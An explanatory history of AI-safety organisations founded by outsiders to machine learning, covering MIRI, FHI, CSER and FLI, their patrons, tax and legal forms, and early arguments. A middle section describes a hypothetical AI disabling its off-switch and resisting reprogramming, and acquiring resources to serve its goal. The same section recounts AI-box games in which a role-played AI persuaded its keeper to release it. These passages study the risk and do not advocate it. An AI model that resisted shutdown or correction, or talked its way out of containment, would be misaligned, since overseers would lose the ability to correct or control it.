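# AI-safety organisations founded by scientists from outside machine learning: their origins, funding and influence

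## Who the outsiders were and how their organisations are paid for

People from outside machine learning have founded a small group of organisations to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. A philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Two cosmologists and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, in 2014.

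The founders share a concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), credits it with making the subject a systematic field of study in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He describes how three researchers used the fossil record to estimate an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humanity. Sandberg takes the result as a strong case that the risks people create are larger, which helps to explain why the founders focused on technology.

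AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes research, technical standards and public policy. AI alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Alignment includes research into why a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, while safety also covers work such as testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen. Much of the early concern was about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Much of the funding for AI safety has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

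### The founders and their fields

An outsider here is a founder whose training and reputation come from a field other than machine learning. Martin Rees, the astronomer among CSER's founders, clearly fits this definition, but others fit less well. Bostrom made his name as a philosopher but had also studied physics and computational neuroscience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer behind MIRI, taught himself and holds no degree, so he came from no academic field. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist when he helped to found FLI and later turned his research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to machine learning. His co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna trained as a statistician and became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, which makes her an insider by most standards.

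Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI, is the hardest to classify as an insider or outsider. The Singapore Conference on AI's profile, *Jaan Tallinn*, describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and a former investor director of DeepMind. He did no machine-learning research, but his role at DeepMind put him close to people who did.

The label "outsider" describes where a founder's authority came from at the start, and is a poor guide to the staff that founders later hired. FHI, for example, hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

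| Organisation | Founded | Founders' disciplines | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Self-taught writer; internet entrepreneurs | Independent US charity |
| FHI | 2005 (closed 2024) | Philosophy | University centre, Oxford |
| CSER | 2012 | Philosophy, astronomy, software engineering | University centre, Cambridge |
| FLI | 2014 | Cosmology, psychology, statistics, software engineering | Independent US charity |
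| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Philosophy | University centre, Cambridge |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2017 | Political science | Programme inside FHI; independent since 2021 |
| Newer research groups | From 2021 | Physics, mathematics, neuroscience | Mostly independent non-profits |

### Scientists who warned about their own work

Scientists had organised against dangerous technology before. In 1945 researchers in Chicago who had worked on the atomic bomb started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that explained nuclear weapons to the public and argued for international control of them. Its Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover in 1947, still shows how close its editors think the world is to disaster.

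The Pugwash conferences began in a Nova Scotia village in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of the hydrogen bomb. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War talked in private and reported back to their governments, and historians partly credit these talks with laying the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project.

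The third precedent comes from biology. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms, and they largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments judged more hazardous. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

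The core members of both earlier groups, the bomb physicists and Berg's biologists, were warning about their own fields. The physicists knew what the weapon could do because they had built it, and the biologists could halt the experiments by not doing them. The founders of MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI were warning about someone else's field, so they had no experiments of their own to suspend and no standing with AI researchers. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted whether AI safety contained any real science, and that FHI staff began to publish at AI conferences partly in response.

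Being outside a field also has advantages. A cosmologist does not lose a career if AI research slows down, and a philosopher can spend years on a question that no computer-science department would fund. But people who do not build a technology can misjudge how it will develop, and those who do build it have no particular reason to listen to them. The contrast with the nuclear scientists' movement is a matter of degree, since Bertrand Russell was a philosopher and Jaan Tallinn had money in DeepMind. Tallinn also sits on the Board of Sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

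Without laboratories or a professional body of their own, the outsiders had to build institutions from scratch. They used two legal forms.

### The university centre and the independent charity

A university centre is not a separate legal entity, so the university employs its staff, holds its money and is responsible for its work. In exchange, the founders get the university's name, its students, and colleagues in every discipline. The name mattered a great deal to founders whose subject sounded like science fiction. Sandberg notes that academic funders prefer work with an established track record and a clear disciplinary home, both of which FHI lacked at first.

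Belonging to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy limited FHI's control over its own affairs. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and according to Sandberg it was nearly impossible to make a senior hire whose home discipline lay in another faculty, even though FHI worked on AI and pandemics. Because the university could hardly ever dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. One administrator defined "the Oxford" as a unit of bureaucracy equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

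From 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions, the Faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased, and the Faculty might well describe these years differently. He concedes that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how others in Oxford would receive its messages. Whichever side was right, a university can legally close a founder's institute that still has money.

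An independent US charity answers to its own board, so no university faculty can freeze its hiring. FLI is a Pennsylvania non-profit, tax-exempt as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts. The five directors listed on its *Our people* page are the same five named on its first tax return, for 2014. No outside body appoints the directors or can easily remove them, short of action by the tax authorities, a state attorney general or a court.

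Overheads differ too. Universities commonly take a share of outside grants to pay for buildings and administration, while charities pay for these directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 put management and general costs at $1.9 million out of $46.2 million in total spending, or 4%. The share is low partly because $26.7 million of the spending was grants to other charities, which take relatively little staff time per dollar. Management and general costs were nearly 10% of the remaining spending.

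US charity law limits lobbying. A 501(c)(3) organisation may not make attempts to influence legislation a "substantial part" of its activities, a test that the law firm Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) calls vague. A charity that loses its exemption for failing this test can owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying costs, according to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe 5% as well.

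A charity may instead elect a formula, which the IRS publishes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The formula limits lobbying to 20% of the first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A group that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, an eighth of its budget. A charity reaches the $1 million cap at $17 million of spending, so one that spends $46 million can use only about 2% of it for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if it lobbies far too much over four years. Research, conferences and general public education do not count as lobbying under the formula.

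American charities that want to lobby more often set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. British universities face no comparable numerical limit. British charity law allows campaigning that serves a charity's purposes but forbids party politics, and in practice academics mostly influence policy through evidence and advice. At least eight FHI researchers spoke to the UK parliament by invitation, and several junior ones went on secondment to government.

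### Gifts, reserves and tax returns

A donor ties a restricted gift to a purpose or a period, while the recipient may spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission. FLI has received both kinds from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The first grant paid for additional research proposals in one competition, and the second supported FLI's general work.

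The conditions attached to its funding shaped what FHI studied. In its first years, the institute took European Union money for a project on the ethics of human enhancement and had to deliver specified reports in return. A comment from that period, reproduced by Sandberg, attributes the institute's scattered output to a lack of unrestricted funds, because staff had to seek academic grants and then do the less relevant work that came with them. Sandberg advises successors to value long-term money with few conditions over larger sums. FHI's experience only partly supports this advice. Its largest grant came with generous terms, but much of it went unspent because the Faculty would not let the institute hire.

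An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests so that it can live on the proceeds. In a true endowment, the donor forbids the organisation to spend the capital. If the organisation's board chooses to set the money aside, the fund is a quasi-endowment, and the board can later decide to spend it. The IRS's *2008 Form 990 Glossary* (2008) treats "quasi-endowment" and "board-designated endowment" as the same thing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin as unconditional on its *Finances* page and adds that part of it "serves as an endowment". Because the gift was unconditional, that part is a quasi-endowment. Auditors found no donor restrictions on any of FLI's net assets at the end of 2025.

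Those net assets came to only $4.3 million, about five weeks' spending, so FLI itself cannot hold most of the reserve. Its accounts list seven related organisations, which are legally separate non-profits whose boards include FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. Since a single donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue that year, Lightcone must be that donor. Lightcone probably also holds most of the reserve. Such arrangements are lawful and common, but they mean that the accounts of any one body can give a poor idea of how much money the whole group has.

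Donor-advised funds put another step between giver and recipient. The donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity and keeps the right to advise on grants. The charity then has legal control of the money, as the IRS explains. In an example from IRS testimony on charitable giving, someone contributes $1 million, deducts all of it that year and recommends recipients in later years. The sponsor may reject a recommendation, though it seldom has reason to. The recipient's records of the grant may name only the sponsor.

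Most of what the public knows about the finances of US charities comes from Form 990, their yearly public tax return. It lists income, spending, assets, senior pay and the larger grants to American organisations. Charities with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version, and the smallest file only a brief notice. Oxford and Cambridge file no equivalent for their centres, which is one reason FLI's money is much easier to trace than FHI's or CSER's.

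The form still needs careful reading. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in its database of returns, lists Tegmark's 2024 pay from FLI as zero, but the next column shows $457,840 from related organisations. The same page records no salaries from 2014 to 2020. FLI began with volunteers, as its *About us* page recounts, but Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that FLI had just hired someone to run its news section. FLI may have paid such people as contractors, whose fees go on a different line.

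Donors' names are the largest gap in the public record. Charities must report their substantial contributors to the IRS on Schedule B, but those names are exempt from public disclosure, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one person or family, have no such exemption. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) describes a rule change under which most other tax-exempt groups, including 501(c)(4) organisations, no longer have to report donors' names even to the IRS. The public knows that Buterin, Tallinn and Elon Musk donated to FLI because they or FLI chose to disclose it.

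## The first organisations and their patrons, 2000 to 2011

The first AI-safety organisations grew out of online groups of the 1990s, where enthusiasts discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Many were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg belonged to one such group, the Extropians, years before they worked together at FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, sent his plan for building a superhuman AI to the group's mailing list. All three wanted advanced technology to arrive before they began to focus on its dangers.

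The Foresight Institute was the oldest organisation in this circle. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson, who had studied chemistry, founded it in California in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation*, published the same year, Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves could multiply out of control. Foresight nevertheless favoured the technology, and in 2000 it issued guidelines against building machines able to copy themselves outside controlled conditions. Yudkowsky was a "Senior Associate" of Foresight and rushed to release a paper on AI design for its gathering in May 2000. The institute is still active, and in 2024 it took in $9.4 million and spent $3.8 million, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*.

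### How MIRI changed its purpose

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, began as a project to build advanced AI. In its tax returns up to 2006, it stated its purpose as creating a friendly AI that could improve itself, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the long-term aim was to bring about the Singularity directly. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people take over designing still smarter ones. That year the institute began developing a programming language, Flare, for this purpose, but cancelled the project in 2003.

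Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and act on it. On that view, safety required largely no separate effort, and each year of delay meant deaths that the machine could have prevented. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. It could predict the world extremely well and use its predictions for whatever purpose its design happened to give it. Someone would therefore have to get the purpose right before switching the machine on. He still meant to build an AI, but he now thought it dangerous for anyone to finish one before solving that problem.

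The institute's work changed more slowly than its founder's opinion. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became its director of research in 2007, and the next year the institute helped pay for the start of OpenCog, his open-source attempt at a general AI. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute had turned away from OpenCog. From that year, the institute's stated purpose was to develop the theory of a safe self-improving AI. Its 2013 statement of purpose put research and public awareness first but still kept the option of building such a system "as necessary".

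Yudkowsky also needed recruits. In 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute was short of "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rational thinking. He wrote it as a long series of blog posts, first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that FHI helped to start in 2006, and then on LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong, and several of its larger donors through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online in instalments from 2010.

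### Who paid for MIRI

Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the institute's start, but the amount is hard to establish. They do not appear in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, which lists only donors of $5,000 or more who wish to be recognised. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's independent reading of the institute's tax returns, begins with the 2002 return. The early returns list Yudkowsky's pay as research grants and include a note that no public donations funded them, which suggests that people close to the institute supplied the money. The sums were small, and the institute held about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

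Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the main patron after the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter he offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to claim all of it. He joined the board of advisers in February 2006 and helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that first met at Stanford in May. In 2007 he gave $125,000, while two other donors, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, gave $123,000 and $75,000. *SIAI* reports that its author had expected many small donors and was surprised at how much depended on a few large ones.

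In early 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that it spent about $500,000 a year. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the other full-time salaries ranged from $36,000 to $60,000. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft. An intern discovered the theft, and the institute then hired her as its compliance officer.

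Thiel's foundation gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1.6 million in all and stopped after 2015. Open Philanthropy has since given nearly ten times as much. The largest donor may be an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, apparently in order of size, and the investor comes first.

MIRI gave up hope that technical research would succeed in time, and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priority. It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The institute has been drawing on its reserves. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million against revenue of $1.5 million and ended the year with assets of $16.5 million, according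 to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom came to the same subject through academia. His first degree, at Gothenburg in Sweden, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, so he had more formal training in AI than Yudkowsky. By 2001 he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford and was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence and nanotechnology.

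Bostrom's patron was James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough repeats a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Bostrom certainly put his case to the university's fundraising office and got a small part of the money. According to Sandberg, FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift. The first grant paid for a director and three researchers for three years.

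FHI's early work went well beyond the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a book of essays on the same subject. AI was one of many dangers the book covered, along with asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and contributed to the book.

FHI's move towards AI began with another book, on existential risk in general, which Bostrom started in 2009. He found that the chapter on AI kept growing. FHI staff had also decided that human enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than they had thought. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk and Bostrom circulated an early manuscript. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller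 that Elon Musk and Bill Gates both praised.

The book transformed FHI's finances. Until 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Martin School, and about 20% each from the insurance company Amlin and private donors. The gifts and grants Sandberg lists for those years total a little over £4 million. Amlin's share paid for a study of whether insurers run a common risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models, which was useful but not closely related to human extinction. FHI researchers then received $1.8 million from FLI's first grant round, and further grants followed of €2 million from the European Research Council and £1.6 million and £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. FHI grew to about 40 people, some of whom did experimental work on AI. Jan Leike, for instance, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's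 ratings of the models' answers.

### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford and FHI's staff explain the institute's closure in April 2024 differently. The university acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field, but its only public explanation was that it regularly reviews how best to organise research. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason was a lack of administrative capacity to manage FHI. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the Philosophy Faculty had meant its restrictions to throttle the institute. One of them, Jan Kulveit, had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and was offered a grant to extend it worldwide. The extension never happened because the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept.

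The Faculty had complaints too. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. They used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filing risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These offences were trivial, but some people within FHI also thought it behaved badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager, wrote that FHI's uncooperativeness constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

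In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to the Extropians in which he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Critics of the apology included some of his own staff. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze began more than two years before he published the email, so the email cannot have started the quarrel, though it may have made the institute harder to save. Staff had discussed leaving Oxford or moving to the physics department, but did neither.

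Most of this evidence comes from FHI's side. The Faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, and Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, also funds the magazine *Asterisk*, which published Ough's article. But the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group with some of the same interests, outlasted FHI in the same Faculty, so the subject matter alone does not explain the closure. The long fight over administration, to which both sides contributed, probably explains most of it.

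### The early argument for AI risk

MIRI and FHI gave later founders an argument about any machine that works out which actions best serve a goal and then takes them. Bostrom's example, from 2003, is a machine built to make paperclips. Its designers want a reasonable number of paperclips and no harm to anyone. They specify only the number, because they can measure it and a full list of everything else they care about would be very hard to write.

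A weak machine with this goal is harmless. But a machine capable enough to understand its situation might predict that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps running and 10,000 if its operators switch it off tonight, and that disabling the switch would take the time it needs to make 1,000. It would then disable the switch, without fear or malice, because 999,000 is more than 10,000. In general, the machine resists whenever *V* − *c* is greater than *W*, where *V* is the amount of its goal it expects to achieve if it keeps running unchanged, *W* is the amount it expects to achieve if people correct it, and *c* is the amount it would lose by resisting.

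Changing the machine's goal counts as a loss for the same reason. If the operators reprogram it to promote human welfare, it will make fewer paperclips, and it evaluates the change by its current goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and energy, because they all raise the number of paperclips it can expect to make. A machine built to prove theorems or cure a disease would have the same reasons to stay on and gather resources. Many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, a pattern Bostrom later called instrumental convergence.

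The argument also depends on a premise Yudkowsky had once rejected, that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If the thesis were false, a sufficiently intelligent machine might realise that people did not want so many paperclips and stop making them. People who accept the thesis reply that the machine might well realise this but would have no reason to act on it.

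Some of the outsiders' ideas came from other researchers. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a background in machine learning, published one of the clearest accounts of why goal-seeking systems would protect themselves and gather resources. Yudkowsky and Bostrom connected these ideas and built institutions to work on them.

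Most AI researchers who considered the argument were unconvinced. In 2008 and 2009 the main American society for AI research, under its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members were generally sceptical that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, although they wanted more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems. They had good grounds for doubt, because no existing system worked as the argument described. A chess program pursues a goal, but it can only choose moves on a board, so it cannot affect its power supply. The argument applies only to a system that knows it can be switched off, can act in the wider world and plans far enough ahead for being switched off to matter. In 2009 nobody knew how to build such a system or whether anyone would.

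The reply was that the argument depends on how goal-seeking works in general, so it does not need an example. If the first system that fits the description is also powerful enough to resist correction, the evidence will come too late. The biologists at Asilomar had likewise agreed on precautions before any accident. This is a fair defence of starting early, but it leaves open what to work on. MIRI turned to the mathematics of idealised agents and had no way to test whether its results would apply to real machines. This objection was serious in 2011, but it is much weaker now that researchers can test AI agents that plan and act.

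Some critics thought that people could simply keep a dangerous AI isolated. To test this, Yudkowsky played an AI in text conversations, each with a volunteer who had the power to release it and intended not to. Volunteers let him out in two games in 2002 and another in 2005. He kept the transcripts secret and later lost two more games, so the results show only that a determined person can sometimes talk another into releasing them.

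In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI to donors. He suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool, much as a map program works out a route and leaves the driving to a person, and that such a system would have no reason to resist anyone. MIRI's staff answered that a tool that could produce complicated plans could still produce dangerous ones, and that its users would be tempted to let it carry out the plans itself.

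### Small budgets and little standing

The last organisation of this period, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took a different approach to the evidence. Seth Baum, a geographer, and Tony Barrett, whose doctorate was in engineering and public policy, founded it in 2011. Both were risk analysts, and they studied AI alongside nuclear war and other hazards. They later analysed AI catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to the combination of failures needed to cause it. The method shows which assumptions matter most, though it does not supply the missing data. The institute has no central office and has generally run on a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less.

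MIRI and FHI also had little money. Together they probably spent about $1 million in 2011, roughly what FLI spent every eight days in 2025. This was enough to employ a handful of writers and philosophers, but not to fund a research programme in computer science departments, where the people who might have tested the argument worked.

Scientific recognition was also scarce. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in its third edition, in December 2009. But Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had no degree, and the institute was better known for a conference on futurism than for its papers. Its new director, Luke Muehlhauser, largely accepted Karnofsky's criticism of how it had been run. FHI was part of Oxford, but its members were mostly philosophers, and AI researchers had little reason to read their work. None of these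 groups had a founder whom the public already knew as a scientist. Jaan Tallinn, who helped match up to $125,000 in gifts to MIRI in the winter of 2010 to 2011, soon began to work with scientists who were already publicly known.

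## The founding of the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, 2012 to 2014

Between 2012 and 2014, Jaan Tallinn co-founded two organisations. The first was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The second was the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and two doctoral students. Several of these people already knew one another through the Foundational Questions Institute, a small physics charity that Tegmark and Aguirre had founded in 2005.

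### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father with a government job let a few bright children use mainframe computers. With two schoolmates he made *Kosmonaut*, which in 1989 became the first Estonian computer game to be sold abroad. He earned a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu in 1996, with a thesis on interstellar travel through warps in spacetime. He later wrote software for Kazaa, a file-sharing program whose technology became the basis of Skype in 2003. He sold his shares in Skype when eBay bought the company two years later.

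In 2007, while looking for something to do, Tallinn came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. The essay, written in the 1990s when Yudkowsky still welcomed the prospect, predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation within thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to download Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, and sort them by date on his phone. He spent most of a year reading them. The idea that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2018 interview on the Effective Altruism website, he said he had found it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

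Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, and the two talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. The magazine's chronology puts the meeting in about 2009. Afterwards Tallinn gave MIRI $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000. He was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches, hoping that one would succeed. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that he looked for problems where his own effort would make the most difference. He thought inequality and global warming were important but did not expect to change much about either.

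Tallinn has also invested in companies that build advanced AI, including DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started because they thought OpenAI cared too little about safety. Tallinn welcomed a company with that focus, but told a reporter in 2023 that Anthropic was also "proliferation" and that he was not sure anyone should be doing such work. His investments give him access to the people who build the systems he worries about, and he also stands to profit from an industry whose dangers his grantees study.

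### A taxi in Copenhagen

CSER began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Huw Price shared the taxi to a conference dinner with Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, and asked what he was working on. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an article for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases causes roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States, so this was an extremely high estimate. Price noted that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic.

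Before he met Tallinn, Price knew the argument about an intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who considered it urgent, let alone someone with a successful career in software. Tallinn tells the story the same way and credits his own reputation as a practical programmer. So Price changed his mind because of who was making the argument, which is a sensible way for a non-expert to decide what deserves attention. But Tallinn's expertise was in peer-to-peer networks, and he had never done AI research.

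Price was about to move from the University of Sydney, where he directed the Centre for Time, to the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge. He already knew Martin Rees, the master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees needed little persuading, as he had given civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback in *Our Final Century* (2003), and he worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could help bring Rees and Tallinn, and their circles, together. He and Rees invited Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, and during the visit the three agreed to set up a centre (Hebden 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes*).

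The founders wanted the centre for somewhat different reasons. Under Rees's influence it quickly took on engineered organisms, runaway climate change and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Tallinn told Popular Science that subjects such as climate change were "really just gateway drugs" that would draw people in until they took AI seriously. A broad programme suited both Rees and Tallinn, and it meant CSER did not depend on one disputed forecast. But only part of the centre's effort went to AI, the risk that had brought Price and Tallinn together.

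### The argument Price made

Price's article was the centre's first statement of its purpose to a large readership. He defined existential risks as roughly those that are "our fault", meaning catastrophic risks to the species from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied those risks more thoroughly and he thought they were probably smaller.

Price's argument about AI has three premises. The first is that human intelligence is a product of biological accident, limited by the size of the birth canal and the energy the body can supply. The second is that this intelligence has hardly changed for thousands of years and is the reason people dominate other species. The third is that technology will probably remove the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that outperform brains. If all three are true, the one constant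 behind human success will begin to change, and Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would fare well.

Most objections concern the third premise. Price answered doubts about whether anyone can say what intelligence is by arguing that the definition is unimportant. People control their environment better than other animals do, and the question is whether machines could control it better still. A machine might do that even if it could never write philosophy. When others pointed to AI's record of disappointment, he answered that the brain is physical and can be studied, so people can in principle copy how it works. He also asked sceptics how far they thought machines could get and, if a machine could match a fish or an early mammal, what evolution did next that no machine could do.

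These replies show that machines of this kind are possible, but they provide much less evidence about when anyone might build one. The timing was what divided Price from most AI researchers in 2013. He responded partly by asking whether readers would bet their grandchildren on the sceptics being right. One could ask the same question about many imagined disasters, so the argument works only if the precaution requires little sacrifice. Price borrowed Tallinn's comparison of research on catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt. The comparison was fair for a small university centre, but it would be harder to apply to a law or treaty that stopped companies from building something people wanted.

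Price claimed no great expertise. He reported that a Cambridge zoologist worried far more about designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

### Building a centre without money

CSER put up a website in June 2012, and its public launch that November attracted wide press coverage. At the time, the centre had no premises, research staff or long-term funding. Tallinn had contributed close to $200,000.

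CSER spent most of the next nine months applying for more funding. Price approached FHI, and in January 2013 the two centres asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The economist Partha Dasgupta joined Price, Rees and Nick Bostrom in leading the bid. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI, also became acting manager of CSER. Tallinn's money paid Oxford for part of his time and funded lectures, workshops and the writing of grant applications. Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to house CSER and help with administration. Being based outside any single discipline may have spared CSER some of the trouble FHI had in a philosophy faculty.

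The European bid passed its first two rounds and then apparently failed. CSER had expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded, but a year later it still did not have one. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the philosopher David Chalmers joined CSER's advisory board. Price explained that the founders had deliberately chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". He also thought CSER had helped make AI risk a much more mainstream topic within two years. The topic did become more mainstream, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the same period and probably contributed more than CSER did.

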